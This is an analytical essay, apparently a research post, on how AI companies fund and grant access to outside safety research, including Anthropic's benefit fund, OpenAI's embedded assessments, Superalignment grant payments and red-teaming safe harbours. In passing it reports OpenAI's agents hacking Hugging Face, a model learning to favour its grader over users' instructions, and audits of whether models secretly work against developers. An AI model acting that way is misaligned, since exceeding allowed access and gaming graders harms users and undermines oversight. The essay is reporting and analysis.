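Anthropic created its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, on October 18, 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported that the company had contributed about 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83.

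Anthropic's board may also add up to another 2 percent of the shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone and stays there, but it doesn't have to. The first such milestone is $124.50.

The amount is huge, but it is not yet a sunk cost because Anthropic has not given up any of it. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board will decide what the fund distributes until it has its own governance, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the filing. The shares don't count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while the fund holds them.

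The fund may do little for research on existential risk. Anthropic said it does its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It wants the fund to do other things, and suggested large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people. Its one detailed example was AI's effect on workers. This division is reasonable for a company that already employs many safety researchers, but it doesn't help outsiders who want to study Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance, and an independent board with a budget for outside safety research would change this assessment considerably.

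### Founders and employees

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of the staff have also pledged shares, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion.

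Very little of this money could have reached a researcher by December 2026. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. Some will then give through donor-advised funds, which hold money already donated to charity until the donor recommends where it should go, which can be years later.

It is also unclear how much will go to existential risk. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that organisations in AI safety and effective altruism would benefit most. But effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, also supports work on global poverty and animal welfare. Groups that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for the money too. If a tenth of the $76 billion from staff and the company match went to research on existential risk, that would be $7.6 billion, about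 four times the forecast in Manifund's bulletin for all funders' giving to AI safety in 2026.

### What a personal gift reveals about the company

An employee who gives Anthropic shares to an alignment laboratory is donating personal property. The company's assets would be the same if the employee sold the shares to buy a house, so the gift is evidence about the employee's commitment rather than the company's. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to test a model for longer or delay its release.

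The founders are a harder case, because they run the company and their beliefs affect what it does. They made the pledge when they started Anthropic, long before anyone could have known that it would amount to $112 billion, and keeping it would be remarkable. But they would still have about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so keeping the pledge in full would hardly limit how they live. The pledge is also to charity in general, so a founder could keep it by giving the full amount to malaria prevention. That would be evidence of the founder's generosity, but it would show almost nothing about how seriously the founder takes extinction.

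The pledge also gives a founder little reason to be cautious in business. Someone who plans to give away most of a fortune can sincerely believe that a bigger company means more lives saved, which is Taylor's argument applied to an individual. That belief could make it harder to accept a delay that costs the company billions.

Anthropic's match is more informative about the company, because Anthropic issues the shares, which reduces its other shareholders' percentage ownership. The programme cost it $541 million in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses. But employees choose the causes, and a generous match helps recruit people who care about charity, so an AI company with no fear of catastrophe could offer the same benefit.

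### The forecast of $40 billion a year

The forecast that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to philanthropy comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 percent of that a year, they would give $37 billion annually. The forecast is often associated with Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave roughly that figure in an interview with the news site Semafor (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

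The estimate depends heavily on the spending rate. At 5 percent, the legal minimum for most foundations, the same assets would fund $18.5 billion of giving a year. At the OpenAI Foundation's recent rate of well under 1 percent, they would fund less than $4 billion. The forecast also covers giving to all causes, not only AI safety. If the owners did spend $37 billion a year and 5 percent of it went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion, enough to double Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026.

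### Watchdogs that depend on AI share prices

Some of that money would go to people who investigate AI companies. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood, a nonprofit, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concluded that independent scrutiny was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget would rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

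That warning applies more to the future than to Redwood's grant. Most of what Coefficient Giving has distributed came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI, so even this money isn't entirely independent of the industry. In 2025 the couple moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Berger told Semafor that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Anthropic's executives favour it and may soon give it much more of their money.

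Suppose a watchdog has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from donors who each give away a fixed fraction of their AI shares every year. If the shares lose half their value, its budget falls to $7 million, and it may have to dismiss nearly a third of its staff. How bad that is depends on why the shares fell. If investors had decided that AI was less powerful than they thought, the world might need fewer watchdogs. But if an AI system had done something terrible, the watchdog would lose money just when its work mattered most.

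Donors can reduce this danger by selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere, or by paying several years of grants in advance. Eyes on OpenAI has pressed the OpenAI Foundation to diversify for this reason. Grantees can also avoid relying on one source of funding. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned this lesson. Many of them learned it in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and the charitable money he had promised disappeared.

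A watchdog might also hesitate to publish something that would lower the share price, though its direct financial reason to hesitate is weak. If its report took 1 percent off the value of its donors' shares, the hypothetical watchdog would lose $60,000 of its $10 million. It would have more to fear from annoying a donor who had worked at the company for years and thought the report unfair. Selling the shares would protect its budget from a fall in their price but wouldn't change that donor's loyalties.

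## Model access, publication rights and other conditions

Even a well-funded researcher with no ties to any donor may be unable to answer the most important questions about a company's AI models, because the company holds the evidence. A grant can pay for staff and computing, but usually only the developer can allow researchers to test a model before release, read its training records or publish what those records show.

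Giving outsiders access can also reveal more about a developer than giving them money does, because a company that has neglected safety has more to fear from outsiders reading its records than a careful company does. This signal is imperfect, since a careless company may not know what outsiders would find. It also fails if the company chooses what they see, because it can then grant access while hiding any problems.

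### What a project may need

Most outside researchers study models that are already on sale. They send prompts and examine the answers, which is known as black-box access. This is enough to find out whether a model will help someone make a virus, but it reveals little about why the model behaves that way. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded what access seven developers offered. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI let anyone download the weights of their best models, while Google DeepMind and xAI released only the weights of less capable ones. OpenAI offered a public service for fine-tuning through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Anthropic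 had recently given employee-level access to one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

Companies that fund more outside research don't always give researchers more access to their models. Meta pays for little outside work on existential risk, but by publishing model weights it gave most researchers more to examine than OpenAI or Anthropic did. That doesn't make Meta more cautious, because people who want to remove a model's safeguards can use the published weights too.

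Some research requires checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to compare checkpoints from different stages of a model's reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as the training went on, the model could increasingly favour its grader's preferences over users' instructions. Outsiders couldn't have done this study without OpenAI's help, however large their grant, because customers get only the finished model.

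Researchers also need enough time. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident.

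*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, describes a case in which Apollo declined to issue a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks.

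Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, including protecting trade secrets and preventing theft of model weights. But regulators in other fields have found ways to manage such problems. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give auditors access to source code and relevant data.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

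After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start with pilots: Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave.

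The terms differ considerably. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on OpenAI's text as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Payment details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| | Task | What the assessor may see | Payment from OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
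| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | Yes | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by examining models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Yes | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
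| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No, but it may take computing or model credits | May publish findings |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Its own report; OpenAI may request redactions |

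This is much more access than outsiders usually get. Apollo is sending six people for four months, a total of 24 person-months, while the three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. The assessors can also look for problems that arise during training and internal use, which the AI Safety Fund's early rule about deployed models excluded.

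The assessors also get much less access than an employee does. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx values conversations with staff because outsiders learn from them what they have missed. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

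OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord requires an external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI already had to make some version of these agreements. Better evidence of concern would be anything OpenAI allows beyond that minimum, such as access to unreleased models and permission for the assessors to discuss their limits in public.

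### Who controls the text

Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, and OpenAI sees Transluce's before release. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also ask Apollo to remove evidence that supports a conclusion, though it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Readers will have trouble checking that last promise because they can't see what OpenAI removed, but Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A report that stated a finding and withheld most of the evidence would still be useful, but readers would have to take Apollo's word for the finding.

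Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell its team. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and have criticised the new terms.

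Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have access to at least one internal-only OpenAI model but can't publish results about it. This is the strictest rule in the published terms. Because loss of control could begin before a model's release, the public report may omit the most important evidence.

The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee should understand the findings, since Paul Christiano is a member. It is a more independent judge than OpenAI's executives, but less independent than a regulator would be because the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's.

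### The dispute with Apollo

Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the evaluation to cover part of a single model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer while negotiations were continuing, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported. Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

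Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how serious the restriction is. But the disagreement matters because Apollo must assess, among others, the claim that training did not encourage models to undermine human control. A single bad example from any stage of training would refute this claim, so access to one stage might be enough to disprove it. To support the claim, Apollo would need to examine every stage where such behaviour could have arisen.

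Nightingale has predicted that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, an honest report would at least prevent OpenAI from presenting the assessment as proof of safety. The argument is public partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI deserves some credit for accepting that right, which has already embarrassed it.

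### Fees, grants and evaluators who refuse them

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for a service rather than giving them research grants, so the payments don't count as funding for external research, even when the assessor publishes something valuable. This is clearest for Goodfire, because OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve OpenAI's models.

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees from the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports payment on the grounds that evaluation should become an established industry whose members earn a fair market price, as they do elsewhere. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations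 that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike a contract for defined work, a general grant could make an evaluator dependent on a client's goodwill.

Apollo's rule becomes harder to apply when companies pool their money. In December 2025, two weeks after Apollo published its policy, the Frontier Model Forum named Apollo as a recipient of a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Forum is a separate organisation, so the grant doesn't clearly break the rule. But Apollo evaluates models made by some of the companies behind the Forum, and some of the money presumably came from those companies.

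METR and Transluce are not taking payment for the OpenAI pilots. The argument for refusing is that an evaluator dependent on a developer's fees may lose them after an unwelcome report, and readers may suspect that it softened its findings even if it didn't. Evidence on how often sponsors influence results comes mostly from other fields.

If an evaluator refuses fees, somebody else must pay its staff, often a philanthropist, who then subsidises the inspection of a company that could easily afford it. An unpaid evaluator also still needs the developer's permission to return, and both METR and Transluce hope to do further work at OpenAI. If the developer can end access whenever it likes, an unpaid evaluator has much the same reason as a paid one to avoid offending it. Free computing is less of a concern when the evaluator can use it only for the assessment, as in Transluce's pilot.

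### Two comparisons from child safety

OpenAI set unusually clear conditions for its grants on AI and teenagers, though these are unrelated to existential risk. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered up to $1 million per project from a total of $5 million. One selection criterion was whether a project could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". Applicants also had to disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest.

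Other conditions give OpenAI more influence. A panel of internal experts and advisers chooses the winners, partly on how well their work complements OpenAI's research agenda. Projects involving ChatGPT may get preference, which is understandable given how many teenagers use it. Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report.

OpenAI strongly encourages grantees to publish but doesn't require it. This protects academic freedom in one sense, since researchers can decide that a weak study isn't worth publishing. But OpenAI could also learn of a worrying result that the public never sees. Requiring every grantee to post the final report would solve this with almost no extra effort.

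In November 2026 OpenAI also announced a child-safety research network whose teams keep control of their conclusions. Those terms are better than the ones at Thinking Machines Lab, which can withhold approval from papers that use its materials. But control over conclusions is most useful to researchers who also have the data they need, and a company that supplies the data can still shape a study by choosing what to share.

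### Protection for researchers without an agreement

Most outside researchers will never work inside OpenAI, so they test models through ordinary accounts. A good test of a model's safeguards can look like an attack on them, because someone checking whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask it to do so, perhaps thousands of times. The company may suspend the account partway through the study, and in the worst case the researcher may face a lawsuit.

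In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would also commit it not to suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other independent reviewers could vet researchers in advance, or suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process.

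Some developers already had legal safe harbours at the time, mainly for conventional security research. How well these protected researchers depended on the wording, because a company could keep the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A researcher who had embarrassed the company would then depend on its goodwill. A technical safe harbour, which protects researchers from losing their accounts, matters just as much in practice, because losing an account can end a project even if no one goes to court.

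One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Vetting would stop some of them, and a promise limited to people who follow disclosure rules would not cover someone who used a flaw to cause harm. But vetting favours people at well-known institutions, who are already the most likely to have friends at the companies.

Developers have since given some evaluators deeper access, as in OpenAI's pilots, but these agreements cover only the named organisations. Evaluators have also begun to standardise their own obligations. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to publish a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities.

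Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how such a rule can work for AI. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it limits to flaws that could do concrete harm soon and have a feasible technical fix. It puts most troubling model behaviour in a separate category. The distinction is sensible because nobody has a reliable fix for a model's tendency to deceive people, and a researcher who had to wait for one might never publish.

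### Terms that outsiders could check

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by a policy research group two months before OpenAI's pilots, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. OpenAI has provided a route for escalation, but the pilots are temporary. Independence would be easier to verify if developers and researchers also agreed to the following:

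- They publish the scope of the work, the amount and source of any payment, and the grounds on which the developer can refuse access or end the project.
- The researcher publishes a list of requests for access and the developer's answers. Transluce has promised to do this.
- The developer has a fixed period to request redactions, for listed reasons only. The report marks each one, and someone outside the company settles disputes.
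- The developer commits any payment in advance, whatever the findings, and the researcher discloses other income from the same company, including money that arrives through pooled funds.
- A second outside expert, whom the developer did not choose, can inspect the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

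## What was pledged, what was paid and how large it is

OpenAI's grants are the easiest to trace because some of the money passed through its nonprofit, and American nonprofits must publish their tax returns. Schedule I of the return, Form 990, lists every American organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose of each grant. An outsider can compare that list with what OpenAI announced. Companies don't have to publish anything similar about the grants they pay directly.

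### What OpenAI's nonprofit paid

Total grants from OpenAI's nonprofit rose from $363,333 in 2022 to $2,641,712 in 2023 and $7,610,333 in 2024. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 payments under the Superalignment programme, the $10 million grant programme that OpenAI announced with Eric Schmidt in December 2023. It also lists a payment for the AI Safety Fund and one to the Center for AI Safety.

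| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
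| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **All Superalignment grants** | **$4,927,000** |
| AI Safety Fund, through Meridian | $1,000,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 |
| **Total** | **$6,260,333** |

These payments made up 82 percent of the nonprofit's grants that year. The rest funded work on subjects such as education, farming and economic opportunity.

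OpenAI's nonprofit had paid at least 92 percent of its 2024 grants by the end of that year. Accounting rules can let a nonprofit count a grant before it sends the money, but any unpaid grants would be included in its year-end liabilities, which totaled $616,733.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave the AI Safety Fund $1 million, the only public figure for a contribution from any of the fund's four founding companies. The fund reported a total of more than $10 million. If the other three companies also gave $1 million each, the four together supplied at most 40 percent and philanthropists supplied the rest. OpenAI may have given more through another part of the company.

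OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists no payment to either programme, but it does list an earlier grant of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. This grant and the later payment of the same amount look like installments of a three-year grant of $1 million. Most of the other 2023 grants paid for work on AI ethics, journalism and democratic ways of setting rules for AI, none of which counts as research on existential risk.

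### Why the missing half proves little

The Superalignment payments from OpenAI's nonprofit come to 49 percent of the $10 million announced. This fits a claim by an Effective Altruism Forum commenter that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If that organisation paid researchers separately, OpenAI's nonprofit paid about half of the total.

The 2023 return is also consistent with a less flattering explanation, that almost all of the $4.9 million that reached universities was Schmidt's. OpenAI's nonprofit received $5,023,159 in contributions that year, compared with $1,611 the year before and $4,433 the year after. The public return doesn't name the donors, but the amount and year are what one would expect if Schmidt had given the nonprofit his $5 million to distribute. In that case, OpenAI's own half would have to be somewhere else.

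One of OpenAI's for-profit companies could have paid the Superalignment grants, and no public list would show them. In the 2023 return, OpenAI described "over $15M" of support in grants and model credits as an achievement of the for-profit companies that the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit itself paid only $2.6 million in grants that year, so most of that support must have come from elsewhere in OpenAI or taken the form of credits.

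The nonprofit also reported no grants of more than $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations in 2024. OpenAI had hoped to pay part of its student fellowships directly to the students. If it did, that money came from another account, as did any award to a laboratory outside the United States. The grants to Cornell and Pennsylvania are each exactly the size of one fellowship, so OpenAI may have paid some fellowships through universities instead.

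The returns show that at least about $4.3 million of the Superalignment money reached researchers, even if all of the nonprofit's liabilities were unpaid Superalignment grants. They don't show whose money it was, or that anyone failed to pay the rest. OpenAI could settle both questions by publishing a list of recipients and the amount each funder gave.

Tax returns are also a limited way to judge a nonprofit that controls an AI company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the finances, but that whether the product serves humanity is an equally important question (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit business, so someone who read only the returns might think OpenAI had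 almost stopped doing research.

### The accounts for 2025

Any late Superalignment payments by the nonprofit should appear in its 2025 figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports about $41 million in grants to more than 200 unnamed organisations. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes awards to 208 community groups for work such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health.

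If the foundation counted all of those awards in 2025, about $500,000 is left for everything else, or up to $1 million if the $41 million is rounded. That would cover a third installment to the Center for AI Safety but not another $5 million in Superalignment grants. Manifund's estimate that the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 is therefore close, and may be exactly right.

Kindora, a site for nonprofits seeking funding, labels 22 of OpenAI's grants "2025", but the same 22 grants, with the same amounts, appear in the 2024 return. Adding the two lists together would count these grants twice and make it look as if OpenAI had spent nearly $10 million on Superalignment and kept its promise in full.

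### Small compared with what?

A $7.5 million grant is large for a university laboratory but very small for OpenAI. The table compares the main payments with the companies' revenue and with Manifund's totals for outside giving to AI safety, which were about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Payment | Amount | Relative to company revenue | Relative to outside giving |
|---|---|---|---|
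| OpenAI nonprofit's safety grants, 2024 | $6.3M | 0.10 to 0.16% | 1.1% of the 2025 total |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5M | 0.02% | 0.4% of the 2026 total |
| Anthropic's fellowships, 2025 and 2026 | About $24M | 0.06% | 1.0% of both years' total |
| Multi-agent safety call, if Google paid for all of it | $10M | 0.0025% | 0.5% of the 2026 total |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, 2026 | More than $130M | 0.4% | About 7.0% of the 2026 total |

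Investor.bg's Bulgarian report *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* gives OpenAI's annual revenue as $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. But its audited revenue for 2025 was only $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investor.bg's figures are probably year-end rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. If its 2024 figure is too high by the same proportion, OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.9 billion. The upper end of the range in the table is based on this estimate.

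The table uses $35 billion for OpenAI's 2026 revenue, because CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its securities filing and its reported third-quarter sales of $16.8 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

The fellowship total is an estimate, and the resilience grants include work that isn't research on existential risk. The foundation is a separate charity, so it is fairer to compare its grants with its own $167 billion of assets. The grants are about 0.08 percent of that amount.

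Revenue is the most convenient denominator because accountants check it, companies can't easily disguise it, and it roughly indicates how much a company has to protect. As a share of revenue, OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was equivalent to $21 from someone who earns $100,000 a year. But revenue is a poor measure of a young company. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and an operating loss of $551 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. If it gave the AI Safety Fund $1 million that year, the gift was 2.4 percent of its revenue but only 0.17 percent of its spending. The same gift from Alphabet would have been about 0.0003 percent of its revenue.

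Research spending is a better guide to priorities, because it shows what else the company chose to study. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. Paying for every fellowship since 2025 would have taken 0.4 percent of that amount. A separate research figure for OpenAI would be more useful than its total costs, which were $34 billion in 2025. Its gift to the Alignment Project was about 0.02 percent of those costs, or roughly the cash OpenAI expected to use up every hour and a half in 2026.

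Several of these companies lose money, so cash is a better measure than profit of what they could afford. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. At 4 percent interest, that would earn the full cost of its fellowships in less than two days.

These percentages don't prove that any company is insincere. A company can care a lot about a problem that is cheap to work on, and more money would be wasted if there weren't enough good researchers to use it. But the Alignment Project turned down many proposals, including 41 that it had shortlisted. At its average award, funding those 41 would have cost about £18 million, or roughly 0.07 percent of OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Some presumably didn't merit funding, but OpenAI could easily have afforded them all.

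The percentages are more useful for judging whether a gift is a costly signal. If being trusted were worth 0.1 percent of a year's revenue to OpenAI, it would be worth $35 million, nearly five times what the company gave the Alignment Project. OpenAI could therefore have gained more than it spent even if it had no concern about extinction. The design of the gift, which left the choice of projects to others, is better evidence of the company's commitment than its size.

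Securities filings could eventually make these comparisons easier, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and judged that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Telling investors to expect lower profits because of safety spending would probably be a stronger signal of commitment than any of the grants in the table.

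### The 20 percent computing pledge

A natural comparison is between a company's spending on outside safety research and its spending on internal safety work. A company that spends heavily on internal work and almost nothing on outside research probably believes in the problem but wants to control the research. But a company could improve its ratio of outside to internal spending by cutting its own safety team. There also seem to be no reliable public figures for internal safety spending at OpenAI or Anthropic.

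OpenAI once promised something close to such a figure. When it set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it said the team would get 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date," to use over the next four years. This was probably worth far more than the $10 million in outside grants. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much computing power it had secured, or whether that included machines it had ordered but not received.

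The promise also covered a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's computing would shrink as the company grew. Even if OpenAI had already secured 0.6 gigawatts of capacity in July 2023, which is what it had in 2024, a fifth of that would be 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025. The pledge, which most people remember as "20 percent", could also mean that OpenAI would spread the fifth over four years instead of providing it in each of them, in which case the team's share would have been less than 2 percent.

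In May 2024, as the team was breaking up, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

That summer Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category than the alignment of systems smarter than people, and could include work OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. The new version may amount to more computing than the original if it covers later purchases. OpenAI has not published the accounts that would show whether it kept either version.

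Even an honest company would struggle to produce such accounts. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as one shared resource for all its work, and it doesn't disclose how it divides that resource. The same training run can make a model both safer and easier to sell. For outsiders to be able to check a pledge like OpenAI's, a company would have to state the starting amount in chip-hours, define which projects count and let an auditor inspect the usage records.

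Outside grants are much easier to check than pledges to internal teams, because someone outside the company also knows whether the money arrived. A Berkeley professor can confirm a grant from OpenAI, but an employee who reveals that the company never provided the computing it promised their team may lose their job.

### Scoring the companies from outside

The best-known attempt to grade developers' safety is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire that it sends to the companies, and a panel of outside experts awards grades from A to F in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, the overall grades were as follows:

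| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for existential safety, the area in which companies can earn credit for giving outside researchers model access, mentoring or funding. But the experts give one grade for the whole area, which also covers a company's own safety research, its internal monitoring and its plans for controlling very advanced AI. A company with a good grant programme could still get a low grade because of a poor plan, so the grade doesn't show what the panel thought of the programme.

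A company can get more credit in the index for an announcement than for a payment, because announcements appear sooner. Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 return on November 17, 2025, about two weeks before the index came out and some 20 months after the first Superalignment applicants were due to hear back. For most of those 20 months, an expert who wanted to give OpenAI credit for its grants could see that it had promised $10 million, but had no record of who had received what. Companies that pay grants directly never have to publish such a record. The institute could use the questionnaire to ask companies how much they paid in the past year, then check a few answers with the recipients.

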